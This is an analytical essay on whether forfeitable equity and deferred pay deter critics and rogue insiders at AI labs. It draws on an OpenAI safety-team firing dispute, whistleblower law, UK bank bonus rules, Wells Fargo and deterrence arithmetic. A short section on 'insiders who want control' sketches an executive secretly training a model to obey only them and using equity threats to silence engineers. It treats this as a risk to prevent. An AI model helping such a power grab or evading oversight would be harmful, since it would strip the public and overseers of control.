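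OpenAI said the fired safety team members had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) but gave no details in public. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would be more serious than a general warning about safety.

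The three disputed this account in a letter published on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her this access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

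OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Representative Greg Casar had already said that the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. The researchers said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, which could be true even if OpenAI had a good reason for each dismissal.

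Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, doubted that the law would treat the researchers as whistleblowers. He pointed out that California law protects people who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety group and thought there probably should not be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly, because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

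Korbak's later statement raises the separate question of which of his disclosures to METR were authorised. If OpenAI had invited METR in as an investigator, some of them were, and the dispute may be about where that authority ended. SB 53 does not resolve this, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI's management. The federal bill would probably not help either, since it protects outside disclosures only to public officials and members of Congress.

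The researchers might have a claim if they had also warned managers about a catastrophic risk and that warning contributed to their dismissal. Korbak and Balesni, who investigated a serious incident, would have a good case for being covered employees. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them even without the warning. The outcome could depend on its records of who shared which files and of Wang's access to the email account.

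ABC News does not mention the researchers' equity. If the usual terms applied, they lost their unvested equity and kept the rest. A colleague with $5 million of unvested equity could reasonably conclude that they might lose all of it over one misjudged message to an outside evaluator.

OpenAI could impose that loss without a special silence clause. The D. E. Shaw order and *McLaren Macomb* deal with documents whose wording an official can object to. Ordinary vesting terms don't mention criticism, but a company can use them against a critic by dismissing the person for some other stated reason. Laws against retaliation address this only if the employee made a disclosure they cover and can show that it contributed to the dismissal.

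### Whether broad protection would endanger security

OpenAI said that its work requires a high degree of trust. A lab has good reason to worry about leaks, since even a well-meant disclosure about its infrastructure could help an attacker find the model weights. An outside group may have weaker security than the lab, and once a document reaches the press, rivals and foreign governments can read it. If the law protected any disclosure that an employee sincerely believed would improve safety, a lab would have to tolerate leaks whose consequences the employee had badly misjudged.

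Broad protection could also make safety staff less effective. In the debate that *OpenAI #8* covers, OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam objected that the Right to Warn letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement. He thought product teams would stop including them in sensitive discussions. If so, fewer of the people free to speak might know anything worth disclosing.

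The signatories of the letter reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* proposed that employees first report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, if an adequate process existed. Employees would publish confidential information only after other processes had failed. Reliable channels could reduce leaks, because worried employees could raise their concerns there before calling a reporter.

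Security concerns are a much weaker argument against protecting reports to the government. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Extending that immunity to reports of serious dangers that break no law would give officials more information, some of which might leak. But officials usually need to know what a model did and how the lab responded, and seldom need the model's weights or training code.

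Legal protection for reporting would also do little to shield a thief. Ding uploaded files to his own account and Levandowski moved files to his own laptop; neither was reporting a danger to an authority. A thief could file a complaint first and then call any dismissal retaliation, but server logs showing that he had copied the weights for a rival would be strong evidence that the company had an independent reason to fire him.

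Private evaluators such as METR are the hardest case. They often understand the technology better than a state attorney general's office, and they can judge whether an alarming test result matters. They may also hold secrets from several competing labs, which makes them attractive targets for spies. Legislators could protect disclosures to approved evaluators that meet security standards and limit what an employee may send, for instance to test results and descriptions of incidents but not code or weights. An employee would then know before writing to an evaluator whether the message would put her equity at risk.

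## Bankers' deferred pay: forfeiture under public rules

Banks in Britain must hold back part of the bonuses of staff who could do them serious damage, and in some cases must try to recover bonuses they have already paid. Regulators introduced these rules after the 2008 financial crisis, when many bankers had collected large bonuses for bets that later failed. AI labs write their own forfeiture terms, but for banks, public rules set the minimum amount of pay that must be at risk, how long it must stay at risk, and some of the conduct that can lead to its loss.

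### How much of a bonus a bank holds back

The rules cover "material risk takers", who include senior managers, traders with authority over large positions and others whose decisions could endanger the bank. Barclays reported 1,746 of them in its 2020 accounts (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, changed the rules in October 2025 together with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave.

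Under the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), a bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. The deferred part vests over at least four years, no faster than in equal yearly instalments. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, and staff must normally hold any shares they receive upfront for a year.

Suppose a trader earns a £1 million bonus. The bank defers £468,000 of it, made up of £264,000 from the first £660,000 and £204,000 from the rest. She gets £532,000 immediately and £117,000 on each of the next four anniversaries. If she earns the same bonus every year, the bank owes her £1.17 million just after each award from the fourth onwards. Unlike an engineer's single four-year grant, the trader's hostage then stays the same size for as long as she keeps earning that bonus.

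The deferral rules exempt small banks, as well as anyone who earns no more than £660,000 in total and gets no more than a third of it as a bonus.

### What puts the money at risk, and who decides

British regulators call the forfeiture of an unpaid bonus "malus". The PRA rulebook lists three situations in which a bank should cut unpaid awards:

- There is reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a material error.
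- The bank or the employee's business unit suffers a material downturn in its financial performance.
- The bank or the unit suffers a material failure of risk management.

For bonuses that a bank has already paid, only the first and third apply. The bank must then make "all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount, even if the person has left. This clawback period lasts at least seven years from the award. For the most senior managers, the bank can extend it to ten years if an investigation is under way before the seven years run out.

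"Reasonable evidence" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, so bankers who commit misconduct are more likely to lose pay. But under the second ground, a careful trader can lose unpaid bonuses because colleagues lost money. Raub's work on hostages predicts that people who can lose a hostage through bad luck will want better terms before they post one.

The bank decides whether to cut pay, usually through a committee of non-executive directors. The PRA's *Remuneration* (2025) describes the procedure the PRA expects. The bank's risk, legal and compliance staff supply information, and the person under investigation can answer the allegations. The bank stops that person's awards from vesting until it decides, and gives its reasons in writing. In setting the amount, it considers fines, losses, damage to its reputation and the number of customers harmed. The PRA can inspect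 the records and take action against a bank that breaks the rules, but it doesn't judge each case.

A banker therefore has more protection against unfair seizure than OpenAI's former staff had, but less than the list of triggers suggests, because the list is a minimum. The PRA wants pay committees to keep "full discretion" to add further grounds and tells banks to describe bonuses in their contracts as discretionary.

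The PRA also expects banks to consider cutting the pay of people who knew about misconduct, or should have known, and failed to report it or deal with it. Bankers can therefore lose bonuses for keeping misconduct quiet, at least from their own managers, whereas OpenAI's departure agreements put people's equity at risk if they spoke. The British approach does not authorise bankers to go to the press.

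### Closing the escape routes

A banker could defeat the scheme by buying insurance against losing a bonus, or by privately arranging for a third party to pay them whatever the bank takes away. The PRA rulebook requires banks to make staff promise not to do either.

A new employer can have the same effect, since firms that recruit senior people often replace the deferred pay they give up by leaving. When a banker moves between regulated banks, the new bank can replace unpaid bonuses only up to their original amount. It must keep the replacement at risk for at least as long as the old bank would have, and must tell the old bank about the arrangement. If the old bank later finds misconduct, it tells the new bank how much it would have cut, and the new bank must then reduce the replacement award or try to recover the money. The banker has a right to contest the finding first, and can sue the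 old bank for losses caused by an unfair process.

AI labs have no equivalent rule, so a rival that buys out an engineer's unvested shares has little reason to punish the engineer for misconduct at the old lab.

### Why regulators shortened the wait

Before the reform, the most senior managers waited seven years to receive their full bonus, and some received none of the deferred portion until the third year. Other material risk takers waited up to five years. In November 2024 the regulators proposed five years for senior managers and four for everyone else. After hearing from banks, they settled on four years for all.

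The reform also reduced how much banks defer. Under the old rules, the 60% deferral rate could apply to the whole of a bonus above £500,000. A senior manager with a £1 million bonus had £600,000 deferred, and could still lose all of it just before the third anniversary. Under the new minimum, £234,000 is still unpaid at that point. Banks can also apply the shorter deferral periods to bonuses they awarded in earlier years, which releases hostages that staff had already posted.

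Some banks wanted a three-year deferral period. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority refused because, in the recent cases it analysed, 70% of the bad outcomes from risky decisions came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. It accepted that some problems would emerge too late for forfeiture, but argued that other rules would limit the damage. Banks can cut any unpaid bonus, including one for a year unrelated to the misconduct, and can still claw back paid bonuses for at least seven years.

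The regulators also wanted simpler rules, closer to those of other countries, so that British banks could compete for staff. That aim is reasonable but unrelated to how long misconduct stays hidden. By the PRA's own figures, three in ten bad outcomes appear after the fourth year. If the banker has left by then and has no other unpaid bonuses, the bank has to recover money that may already be spent.

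### What a longer wait reveals and what it costs

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) sets out the basic trade-off in timing pay. Waiting reveals more about how well someone did their job, because the consequences have time to appear. But people prefer money sooner, so an employer has to promise more if it pays later. The best time to pay is when another year's information is no longer worth the extra pay.

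*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), a later paper by the same economists, examines what happens when a regulator forces banks to wait longer before paying bonuses. In its model, a banker chooses how much effort to put into managing risk. Nobody else sees that effort, but it affects the bank's chance of failing for years afterwards. Shareholders offer a bonus that the banker receives only if the bank survives to a certain date. They want less caution than society does because they expect the government to rescue the bank's lenders in a crisis, which lets the bank borrow cheaply for risky projects.

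Requiring banks to pay bonuses later may not make bankers more careful, because shareholders choose the contract and can change the size of the bonus or the salary to get the level of caution they want. The mandate works only if it makes caution cheaper for shareholders relative to recklessness. The economists compare it to a tax, which would have to fall more heavily on careless banking than on careful banking.

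A mandatory minimum deferral period can encourage careful banking or discourage it, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the cheapest way for shareholders to motivate careful work is a £1 million bonus paid after five years, and the cheapest way to motivate careless work is a £500,000 bonus paid after three. Each extra year of delay raises the cost by 5% of the original bonus. A four-year minimum adds nothing to the cost of the careful contract and £25,000 to the careless one, so it favours careful work. A ten-year minimum adds £250,000 to the careful contract and £175,000 to the careless one. This makes careful work relatively more expensive, so the bank may choose less of it.

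In the full model, a moderate mandatory deferral period reliably improves risk management only when the banker has good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the total value of the pay package, so the bank can strengthen incentives only by paying later, when it knows more. Without good outside offers, the effect of a moderate period depends on how quickly information about risk arrives. A sufficiently long period always worsens risk management.

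Adding a clawback rule for bonuses achieves little in this model. Banks that have to defer bonuses will already make them depend on what they learn before paying, and when competition for staff is strong, they can move pay into salary, which the rule doesn't cover. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators first require shareholders to put more of their own money into the bank, so that shareholders care more about losses. In another theoretical paper, *Does bonus deferral reduce risk-taking?*, Leisen finds that deferral increases risk-taking when asset values are very high or very low.

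The model describes bankers who do what their shareholders want. An employee who steals from an AI lab acts against its owners' wishes, so the lab already has good reason to design an effective penalty for theft. The model applies much better to a lab that rushes out a dangerous AI model because its owners gain from speed. Longer vesting would not prevent this, since the owners could reward speed in some other way.

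### Whether deferral changed bankers' behaviour

The most detailed British evidence concerns pay. In 2016 the regulators lengthened the deferral period from three years to five or seven for some senior staff and left it unchanged for others at the same banks. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) compares the two groups before and after the change. Its main comparison of averages follows 778 people at five large banks from 2014 to 2017, including 298 whose deferral period was lengthened.

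| Between 2015 and 2016 | Longer deferral | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in total pay | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| Average growth in fixed pay | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Share of bonus deferred beyond the legal minimum | fell from 4.7% to 2.2% | fell from 4.5% to 3.5% |

The banks seem to have paid staff for the longer wait while cutting back on voluntary deferral, much as the theory predicts. The delay alone can't explain the whole rise in pay, since Sakalauskaite and Harris estimate that stretching deferral from three years to seven cost a typical banker less than 2% of a bonus. The rest may be compensation for the greater risk of losing the money, but the affected group was also more senior, and some may have been promoted. New rules on senior managers' personal responsibility began the same year, although pay also rose faster among affected staff those rules did not cover. The drop in voluntary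 deferral may not have lasted. By 2017 it was back to 3.3% in the affected group, above the 2.6% in the other group.

*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) examined Britain's first pay code for banks, from 2010. After the code was introduced, risk to the financial system rose less among banks than among other British companies, and more bank chief executives left voluntarily. The result is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to deferral alone, because the code changed several features of pay at once and regulators were tightening other banking rules in the same period.

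In *Bonus Caps, Deferrals and Bankers Risk-Taking*, Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan fitted a model to data on 85 American banks. In their simulations, deferring bonuses had no material effect on risk-taking at any of the banks, but capping bonuses reduced the volatility of earnings by up to 22% on average. The model takes the pay contract as given, so it leaves out the adjustments that Hoffmann and colleagues worry about.

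Laboratory experiments isolate the threat of forfeiture better, though with much smaller stakes. Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that 253 participants making investment choices took less risk when they could lose part of a bonus after bad results. The effect was much weaker when the bonus depended on beating other participants. People also took less risk when their bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss.

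These studies concern how much risk people take with a bank's money, which is often part of the job. None of them measured fraud or other deliberate misconduct, so they are weak evidence on whether deferred pay would stop an engineer from stealing a model.

### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set its branch staff very high sales targets. Thousands of employees met them by opening accounts and ordering credit cards customers had not requested. In September 2016, two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million. By then, the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years. It first estimated that about two million accounts might be unauthorised, and later raised the estimate to 3.5 million.

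Within weeks, the chief executive, John Stumpf, forfeited about $41 million of unvested shares, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, forfeited about $19 million. In April 2017 the board clawed back another $28 million that Stumpf had received in 2016 from shares granted in 2013, and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's unexercised options. The total, including other executives and unpaid bonuses, came to more than $180 million. The board acted under the bank's own policies, because American regulators had proposed deferral rules for large banks but had not adopted them.

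About four-fifths of what Stumpf and Tolstedt lost was in shares and options that the bank had not yet handed over, so the bank could cancel them without collecting any money. This supports deferring pay instead of relying on clawback.

The board's investigation found that the bank's own investigators had counted 63 cases of staff manipulating sales figures in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. Stumpf and Tolstedt lost their shares twelve years later. If the British seven-year minimum had applied in September 2016, it would have covered bonuses awarded since September 2009 but not those from the years when the problem took hold.

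The press, rather than deferred pay, brought the fraud to light. The *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation in December 2013, based on interviews with current and former staff, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. Managers told a board committee that year that the bank had dismissed about 230 people, and the board learned the full number only when the bank settled with regulators in 2016. The board took away the executives' shares after a hostile Senate hearing.

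Some employees had complained much earlier. Bill Bado, who worked at a branch in Pennsylvania, told CNN that the bank fired him eight days after he reported the practice to its ethics hotline in 2013, with lateness as the stated reason. In April 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to rehire a manager who had lost his job in 2010 after reporting suspected fraud, and to pay him about $5.4 million. The bank said it would contest the order. A federal bank regulator admitted that it had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices in early 2010 and had failed to follow them up properly.

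Executives had tens of millions of dollars at stake throughout these years, but they had little reason to fear losing the money while the board, the regulators and the public did not know the scale of the fraud. The hostage for branch staff was their jobs. Many believed they would be fired for missing a sales target, and that threat encouraged them to commit fraud.

### What AI labs could copy

Some features of the British rules would suit an AI lab. Rules set by an outside body would stop a company from rewriting the terms when an employee resigns, as OpenAI did. A lab could also adopt the PRA's procedure for investigations. A ban on insuring against forfeiture would help with engineers who change jobs, as would a duty on rival labs to keep bought-out awards at risk, though that duty would require a law or an agreement among labs.

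Long deferral periods would help labs too. Google took nineteen months to discover what Ding was doing, and a hidden change to a model might stay unnoticed for longer. The PRA chose its four-year period by studying past cases, but there are too few known thefts from labs, and almost no known sabotage, for labs to do the same.

Labs would need narrower forfeiture triggers than banks use. If a lab cut pay after any fall in its value, a researcher could lose money for a correct warning that delayed a product. "Misbehaviour" is also too vague a trigger for AI labs. OpenAI accused three safety researchers of misconduct, and they said they were doing their jobs.

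Banks also have visible evidence of misconduct and public supervision, which labs can't easily reproduce. A bad loan eventually appears in the bank's books as a loss, and a customer can complain about a false account. When someone copies a lab's model weights, the originals stay on its servers and its revenue may not change. Supervisors visit large banks regularly, know what records to ask for and can punish a bank that fails to act. AI labs have no public supervisor with comparable powers over pay. The fraud at Wells Fargo still went on for more than a decade, despite visible evidence and a supervisor.

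Money is also a poor measure of the AI harms that worry people most. When a bank decides how much of a bonus to cut, it can start from the fine or the trading loss. If a lab employee disables a safeguard and nobody exploits the gap, there is no loss to start from, even if many people could have died. The PRA also tells banks to consider failures that caused no loss, and a lab could do the same by setting the forfeiture for each act in advance.

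## Why forfeiture deters critics more readily than rogue insiders, and what could change that

The employers in these cases wanted to prevent acts ranging from giving a critical interview to stealing trade secrets, and some of these acts were much easier to detect than others. The table's entries on detection are rough judgements.

| Case | Who held the hostage | What put it at risk | Value | Chance of detection | What it deterred |
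|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's departure agreements | OpenAI | Refusing to sign, or criticising the company after signing | About $2m for Kokotajlo | Almost certain | Most leavers signed; Kokotajlo refused |
| Google DeepMind's lifetime ban | Nobody, but Google could sue | Criticising Google | No known equity | Almost certain for a named critic | Some staff, but not Liguori |
| Coxon's grant | Anthropic | Leaving within six months | Undisclosed | Certain | Neither his resignation nor his warning |
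| Levandowski's bonus | Google | Theft, if the terms allowed it | $157m when he took most of the files | Low at first | Not the copying |
| Li's shares | xAI, until he sold them | Unclear | About $7m, by then sold | High, but only after the sale | Not the alleged copying |
| Ding's unvested shares | Google | Dismissal | Unknown | Low for nineteen months | Not the theft |
| Skype's options | The company's investors | Resigning, or dismissal for cause | Lee's gain on 150 shares | Certain | Not Lee's resignation |
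| Cantor's instalments | Cantor | Joining a rival, or disparaging the firm | Under $100,000 to over $5m each | Almost certain | Not the six partners' moves |
| LKQ's stock units | Rutledge already had the money | Joining a rival within nine months | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | High | Not Rutledge's move |
| D. E. Shaw's deferred pay | D. E. Shaw | Refusing to state that one had filed no complaint | Sometimes millions | Certain for a refusal | At first, one person's contact with the SEC |
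| British bank bonuses | The bank, under public rules | Misconduct, serious error or heavy losses | £468,000 of a £1m bonus | Moderate | Some risk-taking in experiments |
| Wells Fargo executives' shares | The bank | A board decision | Over $180m in total | Low for more than a decade | Not the fraud |

Employers could hardly miss a resignation, a move to a rival or a public interview, but theft and fraud mostly stayed hidden for months or years.

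The last column makes hostages look less effective than they are, because people who defy a threat get into the news more often than people who give in. OpenAI and D. E. Shaw are exceptions because both asked departing staff for signatures, so their files recorded who complied, and most people evidently did. There is no such record of engineers who decide against stealing, because they don't have to sign anything.

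### A critic and a thief with the same hostage

Two hypothetical engineers each have $2 million of equity that their lab can cancel. If we ignore every other penalty for now, H is $2 million and S is zero in the condition p(H + S) ≥ G.

One engineer wants to warn the public under her own name and would give up as much as $500,000 to do it. The lab would almost certainly identify her, so p is 0.95 and her expected loss is $1.9 million. That is nearly four times what she is willing to lose, so she stays silent.

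The other engineer has an offer of $10 million for the lab's model weights. The lab has a 30% chance of catching and punishing him, so his expected loss is only $600,000, and he steals the weights. To deter him, the lab would need a hostage of about $33 million.

This difference comes more from the size of the gains than from poor detection. The critic's expected loss is 3.8 times her gain and the thief's is 0.06 times his, so her ratio is about 63 times higher. Detection accounts for a factor of roughly three, and the size of the gain for a factor of 20. Even if the lab were certain to catch the thief, he would be risking $2 million to make $10 million.

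Most of the benefit of an employee's warning goes to other people, whereas an employee who steals a model can keep the proceeds. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, lists "massive potential rewards for model theft" among the features of the industry that increase the danger.

A larger hostage could stop the thief, but it would also deter the critic more. Staff awards at Anthropic's listing averaged about $43.9 million per employee. If a lab could cancel that much, the thief's expected loss would be $13.2 million, and he would turn down the $10 million. The critic's expected loss would be $41.7 million, which very few people would accept in order to give an interview.

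### Insiders who want control

A thief can sell a model successfully and still go to prison later, but an insider who succeeds in seizing power will probably escape punishment. The deterrence condition then needs a small change. Let q be the chance that the attempt succeeds and V the value of success to the person making it. If punishment always follows failure and never follows success, deterrence requires

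(1 − q)(H + S) ≥ qV

If an insider has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth $1 billion to them, H and S must total about $111 million to deter the attempt. At a 50% chance, the total must be $1 billion. A $2 million hostage makes almost no difference in either case.

Leaders are even harder to restrain, because they often control the forfeiture. Suppose a chief executive has a model secretly trained to obey no one else, and ten engineers notice. If each has $5 million of unvested equity, the executive can threaten them with the loss of $50 million in total, none of it the executive's own money. Dismissing one engineer for a vague reason would warn the other nine.

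The executive's chance of being caught depends largely on whether those engineers talk. The risk of losing their equity discourages them from talking, so it protects the person who most needs to be restrained. The executive could also involve them in the scheme before they understood it, so that reporting it would mean confessing. Their involvement would then be a hostage for their silence, as in Schelling's kidnapping example, which Raub cites.

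A board can take a leader's shares, as the Wells Fargo board did, but it has to learn of the misconduct first.

### Stock options at companies that falsified their accounts

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tests whether equity keeps ordinary employees quiet. It compares companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011 with every company in an executive-pay database that had no alleged violation. Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches, describes the sample of sued companies as 784 cases at 663 companies, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations.

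While the misreporting lasted, the accused companies granted options on an average of 2.49% of their shares to staff below executive level, compared with 1.62% in the comparison group. According to Posner (2016), a lawyer who summarised the results, the accused companies had granted 2.17% before the misreporting began and granted 1.67% after it came to light.

Comparing the accused companies with one another is more informative. Those where an employee went to a regulator or the media had granted options on 1.37% of their shares during the violation, while those without a whistleblower had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. In total, staff held options on 3.47% and 6.14% of shares, respectively.

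These companies did not have to threaten anyone. An option is worth more when the share price rises, and news of false accounts usually pushes the price down, so employees with many options lose money when a colleague exposes the fraud. Ordinary shareholding already creates this incentive to stay quiet, and forfeiture would add to it. The incentive deters critics more than thieves, because a theft that stays secret doesn't move the share price.

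Call and his co-authors called their evidence circumstantial because they could not observe why anyone spoke or kept quiet. A published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found the evidence intriguing but puzzling in several respects, and called for more research to rule out other explanations. For example, fast-growing companies that are short of cash may grant many options and also feel more pressure to exaggerate their profits.

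Only about 10% of the companies had a whistleblower (Morris 2017, *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*), so the 78% figure rests on perhaps 70 companies. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds. If options silenced everyone at some companies, those companies are missing, and the true effect is larger than the study could show.

Some Wells Fargo employees complained years before the scandal broke, although Rajgopal cited the bank as a place where no one spoke up for fear of losing their job. A company can seem to have had no whistleblowers because nobody acted on their complaints.

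Two later papers look at restricted stock, which is closer to what AI labs grant. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018), an experiment with managers, found that restricted stock could make whistleblowing more likely than unrestricted stock did when there were large rewards for reporting, but could discourage it when there weren't. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (Scheetz, 2021) found that the further off vesting was, the less likely people at private companies were to report, and the more likely people at public companies were. Perhaps the latter want the scandal to be over before their shares vest. If the pattern holds at AI labs, deferred equity would discourage reporting more at OpenAI, which is still private, than at Anthropic since its listing.

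### Thirty people who spoke

The critic in the worked example valued speaking at $500,000, but real critics may value it far more. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, at least 33% also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive.

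Between 57% and 67% of them faced retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered career damage. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unclear. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves, so complicity does not always keep people silent.

A survey reported in Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* supports the same conclusion. Concern for others was the strongest predictor of whistleblowing, both among people who had done it and among people who thought they might. Worry about one's job was largely unrelated to whistleblowing. People who valued loyalty to their own group more were less likely to report wrongdoing, which may matter at a lab whose staff believe they share a mission.

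This is good evidence that some people will follow their consciences despite large losses, but we can't infer much from it about how many people a hostage silences, because all 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample spoke out. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little to publish. At least 43% of those who eventually came forward feared retaliation, and that fear was probably more common among those who never did.

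### Critics who speak and thieves who stop

Modest changes to the worked example can reverse its result. In the table, p is the chance of punishment and the sums are in millions of dollars.

| Person | p | H | S | G | Expected loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named critic | 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | Stays silent |
| Named critic with a stronger conscience | 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.9 | Speaks |
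| Anonymous critic | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Speaks |
| Thief with a $10m offer | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0.6 | Steals |
| The same thief, fearing prison | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 3.6 | Steals |
| Opportunist with a $400,000 offer | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Does not steal |

Opportunists may be the most common thieves. Few engineers ever get a $10 million offer for model weights, but many could impress a new employer with a folder of old designs. For them, $2 million of equity is a strong deterrent, provided they would lose it for stealing and would otherwise keep it. Better detection also reduces ordinary employee theft. *Cleaning House*, a study of 392 restaurants whose owners installed theft-detection software, found that theft fell and productivity rose.

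Anonymity helps critics by lowering p. The employees who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in 2024 and the two who described Google's contracts to the Washington Post all withheld their names. But anonymity also makes critics easier to dismiss. *When Employees Speak Up*, a study of confidential witnesses in shareholder lawsuits, notes that hiding former employees' names protects them from retaliation but makes their testimony less credible. A researcher who wants to persuade the public that a model is dangerous may need to put her name to the warning, as Coxon did.

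Criminal law narrows the gap because it punishes theft and seldom punishes criticism. An engineer may easily lose more from prison and a ruined career than from forfeiting $2 million of equity, but the equity can still change his decision. If the criminal punishment is equivalent to a $10 million loss (S) and its probability (p) is 0.3, a thief with no equity at stake has an expected loss of $3 million and would accept an offer of $3.3 million. Adding the equity raises his expected loss to $3.6 million, and he would refuse.

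How much S adds depends on the prison sentences people expect. Levandowski received 18 months and a pardon, and Ding received just under a year. Either sentence would deter someone with a $10 million offer less than the ten-year maximum for each of Ding's theft counts.

### Why employers rarely demand very large bonds

In theory, a lab could make up for poor detection by raising the hostage to $33 million. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a tiny chance of a huge penalty is the cheapest way to deter crime. Dickens and colleagues attribute employers' reluctance to follow this advice mainly to legal limits on penalties and resentment among honest staff.

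They did not think lack of money was the main obstacle. Most workers can't hand over a large deposit, but employers could take whatever cash new recruits have or pay them nothing at first, and employers seldom do either. Lack of money is even less of an obstacle for AI labs, which already hold back millions of dollars of each engineer's pay.

Punishing innocent employees by mistake is a more serious problem when the hostage is very large. If an innocent engineer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $33 million, the expected cost is $33,000 a year, and a cautious person would want much more in compensation. Dickens and colleagues thought employers could largely avoid mistakes by punishing only on reliable evidence. But a lab that waited for reliable evidence might miss a thief as careful as Ding.

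Very large penalties can also make punishment less likely. Dickens and colleagues observed that managers are reluctant to impose penalties that seem out of proportion to the offence. An arbitrator who would readily take $500,000 from an engineer for copying a confidential file might look for a reason not to take $33 million.

A single maximum penalty also gives someone who has committed a minor offence no reason to avoid a worse one. If the law executes a thief for taking $10, he risks no greater punishment by taking $10,000. Employers can avoid this problem by making the forfeiture larger for worse offences, as Dickens and colleagues pointed out. OpenAI's departure agreements put a former employee's whole vested holding at risk for criticism as well as for revealing secrets, so someone who had already criticised the company put no more equity at risk by selling its secrets.

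### Narrower triggers and neutral judges

A lab could make equity forfeitable only after a court or arbitrator has found that the employee committed theft or sabotage. In the deterrence condition, this would cut H to zero for the critic and leave it at $2 million for the thief. It would not make theft easier to detect, and the lab would have to prove its accusation. If arbitrators rejected half of the lab's accurate accusations, the thief's expected loss would fall from $600,000 to $300,000.

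The lab could still dismiss a critic for some other stated reason, and she would lose her unvested shares under the usual vesting terms. To prevent that, her contract would have to let the shares keep vesting until an arbitrator had reviewed the dismissal. Few employers would welcome such a term, because they would be paying people they had fired.

A neutral trustee could hold the equity, release it on schedule and withhold it only on an arbitrator's order. This idea also follows from the theory and resembles Williamson's advice to use arbitrators who know the trade. Executives could no longer cancel shares and leave the former employee to sue. But the trustee and the arbitrator would depend on server logs and witnesses that the company controls. Dickens and colleagues doubted that outsiders could accurately judge whether a worker had misbehaved.

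The forfeited money could go to a third party. Dickens and colleagues credit this suggestion to the economist Lorne Carmichael, among others, and note that baseball teams give players' fines to charity. But if the lab still decided who had broken the rules, it could use the threat of forfeiture as leverage, as in their Red Cross example, so this reform works better alongside a neutral judge. The lab would give up compensation, which matters little when the stolen model cost far more than any engineer owns. Punishment would also be less likely, because the lab would have less reason to pay for a long arbitration.

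Many people have proposed exempting safety disclosures. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter wanted companies to do this voluntarily, and Senator Grassley's bill would require companies to exempt many reports to officials. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers in the industry. Beri and Baker recommend a ban on retaliation, ideally one that officials enforce without waiting for a complaint.

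An exemption helps only if the employee is confident that it covers her. Suppose the critic with $2 million at stake thinks a court is 30% likely to find her disclosure outside the exemption. Her expected loss is still $570,000, slightly more than speaking is worth to her, so she keeps quiet. A broad, simple exemption would reassure her, but it would also protect more of the careless leaks that labs worry about.

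### A bond posted by the company

All of these reforms still require the employee to post the hostage. In Raub's model, the party that might abuse trust posts it. The lab is that party when it asks staff and the public to believe its safety promises. It could deposit a large sum and lose it if an independent reviewer found that it had broken its published safety rules or punished someone for a protected report.

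In theory, the bond must exceed the lab's gain from breaking its promise, divided by the chance that reviewers find out. If skipping a safety test let a lab release a model early and earn an extra $500 million, and reviewers would catch half of such breaches, the bond would have to exceed $1 billion. Anthropic could probably afford that, but a small developer could not.

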